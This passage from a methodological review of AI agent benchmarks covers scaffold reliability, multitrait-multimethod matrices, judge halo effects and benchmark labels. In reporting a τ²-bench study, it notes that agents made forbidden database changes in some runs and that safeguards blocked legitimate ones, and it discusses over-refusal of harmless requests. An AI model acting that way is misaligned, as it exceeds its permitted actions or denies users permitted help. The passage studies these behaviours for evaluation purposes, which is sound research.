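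| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Reliability for agents | Reliability for models | Reliability for models with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published results | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Analysing research data | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
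| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing software bugs | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | Competitive programming | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | Questions that require several tools | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | Long web searches | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Using live websites | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

All nine benchmarks rank agents reliably, with reliability values from 0.935 to 0.994. They rank models less reliably, with values from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding tasks would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.097. The three benchmarks with the most tasks are all among the four least reliable for ranking models.

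On GAIA, for example, differences between models that hold across scaffolds make up about 4.2% of the variance, while differences that depend on the scaffold make up 7.9%. With one scaffold and unlimited tasks, reliability would be 4.2/(4.2 + 7.9), or about 0.35, which is close to the published ceiling. Averaging over five scaffolds would divide the 7.9 by five and raise the ceiling to about 0.73.

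Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similar the model rankings from two randomly chosen scaffolds would be. This inter-scaffold reliability ranges from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard, and the estimates are imprecise.

The imprecision comes from gaps in the leaderboard. Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on just one benchmark. USACO has 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 model-scaffold pairings, so just one model ran on both. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 24 models and 26 pairings, so two models did. These two benchmarks provide almost no direct evidence about whether changing the scaffold would reorder the models, so their figures depend heavily on the statistical model's assumptions.

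Reliability also depends on which models are ranked. If they are all about equally good, M is small and even a well-made benchmark will rank them unreliably. A reliable ranking also doesn't guarantee reliable scores. A different scaffold might lower every model's success rate by 20 points without changing the order, and that drop would matter to a regulator who had set a threshold. Hardy and colleagues found that the scores were less reliable than the rankings on every benchmark, with reliability close to zero on several.

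### Shared and benchmark-specific differences between models

The shared variance (M) and the benchmark-specific variance (MB) help show whether the leaderboard measures one construct or several. If the benchmarks all measured a single ability, differences between models would be the same on every benchmark and MB would be zero, whereas M would be zero if they measured unrelated abilities. The estimates are 0.608 for M and 0.270 for MB, so about 69% of the combined variance is shared. In this statistical model, two benchmarks would also correlate at 0.69 if researchers could average scores over unlimited tasks and scaffolds.

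The raw scores look much less alike. Hardy and colleagues report Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement, for all 36 pairs of benchmarks. It averages 0.22 and ranges from −0.40 to 0.59. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a tau of 0.22 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.34. After allowing for tasks and scaffolds, it is more plausible that the nine benchmarks measure a large shared component plus smaller benchmark-specific ones than several weakly related abilities, as the raw correlations alone could suggest. The shared component also agreed better with four outside benchmarks than a plain average of scores did.

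The 69% figure is uncertain, however. The 95% interval for the standard deviation of shared differences (0.52 to 1.07) overlaps with the interval for benchmark-specific differences (0.12 to 0.80). Hardy and colleagues repeated the analysis with four other statistical methods. Three gave shares between 62% and 76%, but the fourth, which compares distances between outcomes, gave only 27%. Hardy and colleagues think the leaderboard's uneven coverage probably explains this difference, so they prefer their main estimate.

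Their model also assumes that every pair of benchmarks is equally related, so it cannot detect an ability that coding benchmarks share with one another but not with customer service benchmarks. It cannot identify what all the benchmarks share either, which might be a skill or simply the advantage of larger models. Because the data record only success and failure, the analysis covers only the structure of utility, not efficiency or integrity.

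The same variances show why the correction for attenuation needs a reliability that doesn't count benchmark-specific ability as error. Hardy and colleagues' figure of 0.44 for a single benchmark does count it as error. Two benchmarks with different scaffolds should also correlate at about 0.44, so correcting with that figure would always give a correlation of about 1, whether or not the benchmarks measure one ability.

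A suitable reliability counts everything a model does consistently well on that benchmark as signal. With many tasks and one scaffold, it is (0.608 + 0.270)/1.311, or 0.67, where 1.311 is the sum of the first four variances in the earlier table. Two benchmarks with different scaffolds should correlate at 0.608/1.311, or 0.46, and the correction gives the correct value of 0.46/0.67, or 0.69. If both used the same scaffold, its effect on each model would be common to both scores, raising the correlation to (0.608 + 0.130)/1.311, or 0.56. The correction would then give 0.84, which overstates how similar the two abilities are.

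Safety scores seem to have less in common with one another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models, directly and through three scaffolds, on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Among the five models with complete data, the reliability of an average safety score was 0.251. Differences between models that depended on the benchmark made up 58.8% of the random variance, which suggests that a model that did well on one benchmark often did poorly on another.

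This is weak evidence that safety consists of several traits, because the 95% interval for the reliability runs from 0 to 0.879. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58. Gringras concludes that the data do not support using a single safety score to decide whether to release a model.

### Consistency over repeated runs

AI researchers also use "reliability" to mean whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat this consistency as one part of reliability, along with robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 165 GAIA tasks and on 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known grading errors. Each model attempted each task five times, with one scaffold per benchmark. They set the temperature,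 which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where they could.

Their measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that solved the task. A task that the agent solves in all five runs or in none scores 1, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. The score falls to 0.36 for a task that the agent solves in four runs and to 0.04 for a task that it solves in three.

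Consistency did not reliably rise with accuracy. It was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on it across both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task.

Part of this pattern may come from the formula. If an agent had the same chance of success on every task, raising that chance from 10% to 50% would lower its expected consistency over five runs from 0.71 to 0.20, and raising it further to 90% would bring consistency back to 0.71. The effect is smaller for real agents because they find some tasks easier than others. Still, a weak link between accuracy and this measure does not show that consistency is a separate trait. The low scores do show that even the best models often solve a task in one run and fail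 it in the next.

An inconsistent agent can still have a reliable place in a ranking, because luck averages out over many tasks. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on each task, the standard error of its success rate would be about 3 percentage points over 300 tasks and about 13 points over 15 tasks. Even when agents repeat their results perfectly, a new scaffold may change how the underlying models rank.

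With few tasks, it is hard to distinguish a scaffold's effect from luck. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with four scaffolds on 15 τ-bench retail tasks. The success rate ranged from 53.3% to 73.3%, a difference of three tasks. When the researchers reran the best-scoring scaffold without changing anything, its rate rose to 86.7%, a difference of two tasks.

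On larger benchmarks, chance can also determine which of two closely matched agents scores higher. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. They warn that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) examines a harder case, in which each comparison rests on a single task. The researchers gave coding agents four scientific tasks, such as using images to estimate how far away galaxies are, and varied the model, the time limit and the instructions. Each of the 432 configurations attempted each task five times. In 42% of the configuration-task pairs, the agent submitted an answer in some runs but ran out of time in others. The researchers estimate that comparing two configurations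 reliably takes about five runs of each.

Some researchers summarise repeated runs with an intraclass correlation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines this as the share of the variance in one agent's results that comes from differences between tasks, with the rest coming from differences between runs of the same task. Defined this way, a high intraclass correlation does not show that a benchmark ranks agents reliably. If ten agents all solved the same half of a benchmark's tasks on every run, each would have an intraclass correlation of 1, but their scores would be identical and the benchmark could not rank them.

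## Building and reading a multitrait-multimethod matrix for agents

Reliable scores can correlate even when the traits they are meant to measure are unrelated. If one language model grades agents on both task success and honesty, the two sets of grades may correlate because the traits are related, or because polished writing raises both. Nobody can tell which from that model's grades alone. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a design that can separate the two explanations. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and puts all the correlations in one table.

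The design treats every score as depending on both a trait and a method. For example, an agent's score on a bug-fixing benchmark reflects its ability to fix bugs and anything else that helps it pass automated tests. Method variance is the variation in scores that comes from the method.

The methods have to differ substantially. Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between measures of a trait that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between measures of it that are as different as possible. Running the same judge twice tests only its reliability, while comparing a judge with a check of the final database comes closer to testing validity. Comparing two judges from the same developer falls somewhere in between.

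### An invented matrix and four rules

Suppose a researcher scores the same agents on utility, efficiency and integrity in two ways. The automatic method scores utility by checking the final database, efficiency by adding up the cost (cheaper runs score higher), and integrity by searching the record of each run for broken rules and false statements. The second method uses a language-model judge, which reads the record and grades all three traits. The correlations below are invented. Reliabilities are in brackets, and correlations between two measures of the same trait are in bold.

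| | Utility, automatic | Efficiency, automatic | Integrity, automatic | Utility, judge | Efficiency, judge | Integrity, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, automatic | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Efficiency, automatic | 0.20 | (0.92) | | | | |
| Integrity, automatic | 0.35 | 0.10 | (0.80) | | | |
| Utility, judge | **0.75** | 0.20 | 0.35 | (0.85) | | |
| Efficiency, judge | 0.25 | **0.60** | 0.15 | 0.55 | (0.80) | |
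| Integrity, judge | 0.40 | 0.10 | **0.45** | 0.70 | 0.50 | (0.82) |

Campbell and Fiske gave four rules for reading such a matrix:

1. Different measures of the same trait should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each of those correlations should be higher than the correlations of either measure with a different trait measured by the other method.
3. It should also be higher than the correlations of either measure with a different trait measured by the same method.
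4. The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever methods are used.

The first rule concerns convergent evidence and the other three concern discriminant evidence. The next table gives the comparisons for rules 2 and 3.

| Trait | Same trait, two methods | Highest with another trait, across methods | Highest with another trait, automatic only | Highest with another trait, judge only |
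|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Efficiency | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Integrity | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Utility and efficiency pass rules 2 and 3, although their margin over the correlations among the judge's own grades is narrow. Integrity passes rule 2, with 0.45 against 0.40, but fails rule 3 because the judge's integrity grades correlate more strongly with its utility grades (0.70) than with the automatic measure of integrity (0.45). The gap remains after correcting for attenuation (0.84 against 0.56), so noise does not explain it. All three traits pass rule 4 because utility and integrity are always the most closely related pair, and efficiency and integrity are always the least.

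A halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the ratings of every trait, would produce this pattern. Correlations between different traits average 0.58 when the judge grades both traits, against 0.22 for the automatic measures and 0.24 across methods. The extra correlation appears only when the judge grades both traits, so it probably comes from the judge.

The matrix also gives a clue to the cause of this halo. If the judge gave agents high integrity grades because they had solved their tasks, those grades would correlate strongly with automatically measured utility. That correlation is only 0.40, close to the 0.35 between the two automatic measures. A cause less closely tied to success, such as fluent writing, would fit these correlations better.

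The 0.45 might also be low because the automatic check mostly finds forbidden actions while the judge mostly detects false statements. But that would not explain why all of the judge's grades are so closely related.

These comparisons also need many agents. With 30 agents, the gap between 0.70 and 0.45 would not be statistically significant on the standard test for two correlations that share a measure. Reaching significance would take nearly 50 agents for that gap and about 1,500 for the gap between 0.45 and 0.40. Integrity's pass on rule 2 would therefore be weak evidence on any existing leaderboard.

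### Halo effects in real ratings

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described halo effects in 1920, after finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated 0.63. He could only argue that the correlation was implausibly high. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that demonstrating method variance clearly requires several traits and several methods.

They found that few published measures did well on their criteria. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated between 0.63 and 0.78 with one another, but the ratings of each trait correlated only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that the children differed in one general virtue.

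A bank had the same difficulty when it compared software for building agents. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), a panel watched demonstrations of ten platforms and scored each on nine dimensions, including memory, planning and tool use. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of scores vary together, was 0.98 out of a maximum of 1, and eight of the nine dimensions correlated at least 0.93 with the total. Ali and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect and estimate that the panel measured "roughly one-and-a-half constructs rather than nine".

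That may be right, but the panel used only one method, so we cannot rule out real differences in overall quality. Each dimension's score also counts toward the total it is compared with. And much of the agreement comes from a wide gap between two groups of platforms: five have totals between 61.7 and 69.2 out of 90, and the other five between 32.0 and 43.0. Within the top group, the rank correlation between memory and the total is about −0.15, and Letta, which has the best memory score, comes fifth overall. Neither the high correlations across all ten platforms nor the results from only five are enough to show whether the panel could tell the dimensions apart.

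Ali and colleagues recommend giving raters separate evidence for each dimension, and scoring the dimensions in different sessions or with different specialist panels. The bank did not keep individual raters' scores, so nobody can check how well the raters agreed. Procedure-Aware Evaluation has a similar weakness, because GPT-5 alone judged every check that needed interpretation.

### Splitting scores into trait, method and error

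Researchers can also fit a statistical model to the whole matrix, known as a confirmatory model because they specify its structure in advance:

score = trait loading × trait + method loading × method + error

In the simplest version, methods are unrelated to traits and to each other. The correlation between two measures of the same trait by different methods is then the product of their trait loadings. If two measures use the same method for different traits, their correlation is the product of their trait loadings and the correlation between the traits, plus the method's contribution, which is the product of their method loadings.

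If the automatic checks have no method variance and both methods reflect each trait equally well, a trait's share of the variance in a score equals the correlation between the trait's two measures. In the invented matrix, that share is 75% for utility, 60% for efficiency and 45% for integrity.

For each pair of traits, the judge's correlation is higher than the average of the other three correlations. The difference is 0.33 for utility with either efficiency or integrity, and 0.38 for efficiency with integrity. Each difference is the product of two method loadings, one for each trait. The method's share of the variance in the judge's utility grades is therefore 0.33 × 0.33 / 0.38, or about 29%. The same calculation gives 38% each for efficiency and integrity.

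| Judge's grade | Trait | Method | Error (what is left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 75% | 29% | −4% |
| Efficiency | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Integrity | 45% | 38% | 17% |

A negative share of error is impossible. The 2% error share for efficiency is also too low, since a reliability of 0.80 implies 20% error. The model's assumptions must be wrong for these numbers, even though each correlation looks reasonable.

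Real analyses often fail in this way. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the most complete version of the model, in which traits correlate with one another and so do methods. Software fitting this version often fails to converge on a solution, or returns negative error variances or impossible sets of correlations, even with data simulated to fit the model.

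The complete model cannot be estimated with three traits and two methods. The six scores give 21 variances and covariances, but the model has 22 unknowns: six trait loadings, six method loadings, six error variances, three correlations between traits and one between methods. Adding a third method, such as human reviewers, would give 45 variances and covariances for 33 unknowns.

Marsh and colleagues describe three common ways to simplify the model:

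- Assume that the methods are unrelated to each other.
- Leave out the method factor for one method and use that method as the standard, as the calculation above did with the automatic checks.
- Drop the method factors altogether and let the errors of scores from the same method correlate.

Each makes the estimates more stable but limits the kinds of method effect the model can represent, and experts disagree about which is best.

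Marsh and colleagues prefer to measure each combination of trait and method with several indicators. They estimate the correlations between the combinations after removing measurement error, and then test Campbell and Fiske's rules statistically. Benchmark builders could easily get several indicators by dividing their tasks into three sets and scoring each separately. Finding enough agents is harder. Marsh and colleagues demonstrated their approach on 18,047 students, while a leaderboard usually has a few dozen agents.

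### Whether papers report agreement between raters

A matrix also needs a reliability for each method, which for a judge or a human reviewer includes how well different raters agree. Raw agreement can mislead. If two raters each pass 90% of runs at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

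*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 (47%) report no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. These include the papers that introduced τ-bench and several other well-known agent benchmarks. Three language models independently coded which statistic each paper reported, and their answers agreed well with Caban's (Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.834).

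Caban chose papers to illustrate different kinds of problem, so the 47% is not an estimate for the whole field. Five of the 55 papers also involved no rating, so as few as 21 of 50 may have failed to report agreement when they should have. Caban concludes that about 80% of the papers use an unsuitable statistic, report one incompletely or omit it. That figure is less certain because it requires a judgment about each study's design, and the four coders' estimates ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%.

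Some of the missing figures would be meaningless. τ-bench's scoring program always gives the same verdict on the same run, so there is no disagreement between raters to measure. But a consistent verdict can still be wrong. Caban gives the example of a check that looks for the word "Paris" in an answer about the capital of France. It would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. Finding such errors requires a different method, which for most agent benchmarks is human review.

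### Four evaluators and three human ratings on τ²-bench

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, carried out a comparison of this kind. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini acted as customer service agents on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench. Each model attempted every task three times under each of four conditions, one without safeguards and three with increasingly strict safeguards against improper changes to the database. This gave 2,160 runs, and four evaluators passed or failed each one:

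- Native scoring, the benchmark's own rule, compares the final database and the agent's actions with the expected ones.
- A language-model judge (GPT-4.1 mini) reads the conversation and the tool calls, without the expected outcome or the company's policy.
- A second version of the judge also receives the policy.
- A commit-boundary check compares two facts: whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. It ignores whether the change was the right one.

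Im and a colleague then gave 120 of the runs three separate ratings each, without seeing the evaluators' verdicts. The task rating covered whether the agent correctly handled a legitimate request or refused an improper one, and the policy rating covered whether it followed the company's rules. The commitment rating covered whether it changed data when it should have and held back when it shouldn't. The raters settled disagreements in a meeting.

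The judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of runs when it judged them twice, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%. It passed about 96% of all runs, including 929 of the 1,007 that native scoring failed. At that pass rate, chance alone would produce about 53% agreement, so kappa is about 0.07.

Im also gave stronger judges the complete records of the 120 rated runs. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with the final human ratings, weighted to represent all 2,160 runs. The last two columns count the forbidden changes each evaluator passed and the runs it failed even though the humans had approved them on all three ratings.

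| Evaluator | Task | Policy | Commitment | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 0.818 | 0.653 | 0.758 | 0 | 9 |
| Commit-boundary check | 0.766 | 0.595 | 0.708 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.604 | 0.680 | 0.581 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 0.615 | 0.671 | 0.598 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 | 0.667 | 0.603 | 9 | 4 |
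| GPT-4.1 with policy | 0.615 | 0.666 | 0.593 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.599 | 0.673 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0.580 | 0.460 | 0.557 | 0 | 40 |
| Passing every run | 0.568 | 0.688 | 0.556 | 11 | 0 |

The four GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini judges did little better than a rule that passes every run. They appear to agree more with the policy ratings than with the task ratings only because more runs complied with policy than succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol was much better at judging task success. Giving it the policy made it too strict, and it marked 40 of the 55 fully correct runs as failures.

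Native scoring and the commit-boundary check agreed with the human judgments on task and commitment more often than a baseline that passes every run. No evaluator beat that baseline on policy, so the results provide some convergent evidence for task success but none for policy compliance.

The commit-boundary check caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it could not have missed any. Im counted a run among the 11 if the humans rejected the agent's commitment and the agent had changed data when the task called for no change, and the check fails every run with such a change. Its record on commitment in general is a fairer test. It caught 24 of the 53 runs that the humans rejected and wrongly failed 6 of the 67 that they approved. In most of the errors it missed, the agent made a needed change incorrectly or at the wrong time.

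The human ratings are uncertain. Before the raters met to settle disagreements, their kappa was 0.69 for task, 0.48 for commitment and 0.32 for policy. They had already tried to improve the policy ratings by agreeing to count a run as compliant if it ended in a compliant state, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. Raw agreement rose from 65.0% to 74.2%, but kappa stayed at 0.31 because both raters now approved more runs, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by lopsided ratings, rose from 0.32 to 0.60. The new definition also made the policy rating depend more on the outcome, which probably brought it closer to the task rating.

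Without the safeguards, the agents made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs. The safeguards produced no statistically significant reduction in these rates. In two runs that Im examined closely, the safeguard blocked or discouraged a legitimate change because the shortened record it received omitted the order's status or the customer's identity check.

### What the τ²-bench study lacks

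Im's study has several methods and three traits, but it does not cross them because only the humans rated each trait separately. Each evaluator gave one verdict per run, so a judge's policy score cannot be compared with its task success score, and the study cannot test rule 3 or detect a halo effect. Low agreement between a judge's verdict and the policy rating may also mean that the judge was assessing something other than policy. The study also doesn't measure efficiency.

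The study also cannot show how the traits are related across agents, because it tested only two. With two agents, any correlation is 1 or −1, or undefined if the agents tie on either trait.

A fuller study could use the same tasks, but it would need several dozen agents and a separate judge call for each trait, preferably with judges from different developers. Im suggests turning each clause of the policy into a check on individual events in a run, which would measure compliance automatically. The original runs and verdicts cost only about $100, so the main expense would probably be human raters' time. Im has published the human ratings, so researchers can already calculate how closely the three are related across runs.

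### A proposed geometric framework

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod framework for language models in general. It represents a model's answers as points in a space. One metric, for example, measures how far a model's answers to several rewordings of a question are, on average, from their central point. A large distance means that the wording strongly affects the answer. The framework groups most of its nine metrics under three traits: instability, position (how close the answers are to a target) and coverage (how wide a range of views they express).

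The framework offers no new data. Its matrix has traits as rows and ways of varying the prompt as columns, but the cells contain the names of metrics instead of correlations, so none of Campbell and Fiske's rules can be applied. Sakhawat and colleagues write each observation as the sum of a trait part, a method part and an error, but one cannot estimate the size of each part from a single observation. They also treat instability both as a trait and as the effect of the method, so it is unclear what would count as evidence for the trait.

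Sakhawat and colleagues call the three traits orthogonal but don't test whether they are. They quote only one correlation between a measure of position and a measure of coverage, −0.41, which comes from an earlier study. Their list of ways to vary a prompt, such as rewording it, translating it or assigning the model a role, could still help researchers choose methods for a real matrix. But they say the framework is invalid for formal logic, arithmetic and executable code, which excludes much of what agent benchmarks measure.

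## Comparing benchmarks by label when the design is not fully crossed

A multitrait-multimethod matrix requires every trait to be measured by every method. Public benchmarks rarely fit this design because separate teams build them, each choosing its own trait and scoring method. Desai and colleagues devised a substitute for existing benchmarks. They grouped benchmarks by label, meaning the concept the builders claim to measure, then tested whether benchmarks with the same label rank models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels. Because this method compares whole groups, no single unvalidated benchmark has to serve as the standard.

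### Choosing the labels and the benchmarks

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They took a short phrase from the paper that introduced each benchmark and matched it to one of eleven labels. The four capability labels are reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The seven safety labels are refusal, over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias. They used the category from HELM, a large public evaluation project, when it already had one for a benchmark.

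They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range, which was too little to rank the models. On the other four, three models ranked differently than in HELM, mainly because of answer formats. On bAbI, for example, the instructions required a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

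Ten of the 48 remaining benchmarks also appear in HELM, and the two sets of rankings on those ten have an average correlation of 0.74. This is a weak check on the other 38, because it uses three models and was made after benchmarks that disagreed had been removed.

### Correlations within and between labels

Summarization benchmarks stand apart from the rest. Among the others, the average correlation between two benchmarks is the same to two decimal places whether their capability labels match or differ. A reasoning benchmark therefore tends to correlate as strongly with a knowledge benchmark as with another reasoning benchmark.

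*Benchmark²* (2026) rates each benchmark by its average rank agreement with others in the same domain and treats a Kendall's tau above 0.7 as high consistency. Benchmarks with different domain labels could all pass that test while measuring one broad ability, because the test only checks agreement within a domain.

The average correlation between benchmarks that share a safety label is 0.29 lower than between benchmarks that share a capability label. Many of the correlations within the refusal, safety detection and bias labels are close to zero or negative.

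Some of these labels group benchmarks that measure clearly different things. One of the two privacy benchmarks compares a model's ratings of how sensitive information is with people's ratings, while the other checks whether the model reveals email addresses. The bias group includes a test that rewards models for treating social groups differently when the context calls for it, and another that penalises any gap between groups. Desai and colleagues also ran the first bias test with a prompt telling models to ignore protected characteristics such as race, which works against the behaviour the test rewards.

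A single benchmark can also measure several traits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 81 models to HarmBench, one of the benchmarks in the refusal group. Three traits predicted held-out answers better than one: refusing direct harmful requests, refusing harmful requests set in a longer context, and declining to reproduce copyrighted text. The first two correlate at 0.79, but the third correlates with them at only 0.45 and 0.60, probably because reproducing a text depends on having memorised it. Two well-made refusal benchmarks could therefore correlate weakly if they contain different mixtures of these items.

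Noise may also account for some of the gap. Desai and colleagues did not correct their correlations for attenuation, so safety benchmarks would appear to converge less if their scores were less reliable.

The labels involve judgment. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, counts as a knowledge benchmark here because HELM classifies it that way. Someone interested in integrity might put it with the safety benchmarks, which would change the averages for both groups.

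### One shared trait or two separate ones

Two benchmarks can rank models similarly even though the models succeed on different kinds of item. Desai and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the 37 benchmarks that score each answer as right or wrong. It uses the Rasch model, in which the chance that a model answers an item correctly depends only on the model's trait level θ and the item's difficulty b:

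probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose trait level is one unit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering it correctly.

For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues hid 20% of the answers and fitted the formula to the rest in two ways. The shared version gives each model one trait level for both benchmarks, and the separate version gives it one for each. They then scored each version's predictions of the hidden answers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The test statistic is the AUC of the separate version minus the AUC of the shared one. A value near zero means one trait predicts about as well as two.

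| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

These results mostly agree with the rank correlations. Separating knowledge benchmarks from reasoning benchmarks helps no more than separating two reasoning benchmarks. Some safety benchmarks also behave like capability benchmarks. The gain for an ethics benchmark paired with a capability benchmark is 0.012, the same as for two capability benchmarks.

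Refusal and over-refusal need separate traits more than any other pair of labels, possibly because the formula only allows a higher trait level to raise scores. Suppose that models differ in strictness, which raises refusal scores and lowers over-refusal scores (where a high score means answering harmless requests). Strictness alone would then explain both sets of scores, yet the version with one shared trait would predict them badly. The average correlation between the two sets is in fact negative, at −0.42. Desai and colleagues report reversing the privacy and unsafe behaviour scores to avoid this problem when pairing them with capability benchmarks, but do not report doing so for over-refusal.

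In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a method that allows benchmarks to load on the same factor in opposite directions. They found that two refusal benchmarks lie at one end of a factor they call refusal strictness, and OR-Bench-Hard, an over-refusal benchmark, lies at the other. The refusal benchmarks' correlations with OR-Bench-Hard were between −0.67 and −0.77, so about half the variation in over-refusal remains unexplained. Some of this variation could be skill at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Even though the benchmarks share a factor, a leaderboard should report refusal and over-refusal scores separately, because averaging them would cancel out much of what they measure.

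The Rasch model also assumes that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption on eight safety benchmarks and rejected it on all eight. If one benchmark has sharper items than another, giving each benchmark its own trait can improve predictions slightly even when both measure the same thing, so small gains are hard to interpret.

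The published confidence intervals make the gains look more certain than they are. The interval for pairs with the same safety label runs only from 0.0319 to 0.0326, but it comes from resampling items, not models, so it does not measure how much the result would change with a different set of 53 models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions and found that the methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable results when there are few models or their abilities are unevenly distributed.

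### Testing whether a benchmark has the wrong label

Desai and colleagues also tested individual benchmarks whose labels looked doubtful:

relabelling statistic = average absolute correlation with benchmarks under the proposed label − average absolute correlation with the other benchmarks under the current label

A positive value favours the proposed label. Taking absolute values means that a strong negative correlation counts as a close relationship.

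The main case is BBQ, a bias benchmark. One item says that a man and a woman often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning than with other bias benchmarks, with a statistic of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy was the only bias result from these benchmarks that OpenAI reported when it released GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported when it released Claude Sonnet 4.6.

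The hypothesis about BBQ came from other researchers' earlier factor analysis, so this was a fair test of a prediction. The evidence for a second case, DecodingTrust-Fair, is weaker. This benchmark asks a model to predict people's incomes from details such as race, gender and education, and penalises differences between groups. It correlated more strongly with knowledge than with bias (0.14, interval 0.05 to 0.24), perhaps because a model that knows about real inequalities predicts larger gaps. Desai and colleagues formed this hypothesis from the same correlations they used to test it, which makes the result look stronger than it is.

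To check that the test doesn't favour every proposed label, they tried relabelling the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench as reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. All three statistics were clearly negative, between −0.62 and −0.52.

The safer reading of the BBQ result is that BBQ accuracy reflects general ability more than it reflects whatever the other bias benchmarks share. The result does not show that BBQ measures reasoning in particular. The capability labels barely discriminate, so comparing BBQ with knowledge benchmarks might have given much the same result. Desai and colleagues also did not remove the general factor, which they acknowledge as a limitation. If BBQ accuracy loaded 0.7 on general ability and a reasoning benchmark loaded 0.8, the two would correlate at 0.56 even with nothing else in common.

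Removing the general factor might change the capability results less. If all the capability benchmarks depended on it equally, removing it would lower every correlation in the same way, and same-label pairs would still agree no better than other pairs. Removing it could reveal a difference only if some benchmarks depended on it more than others.

### How much agreement comes from the scoring format

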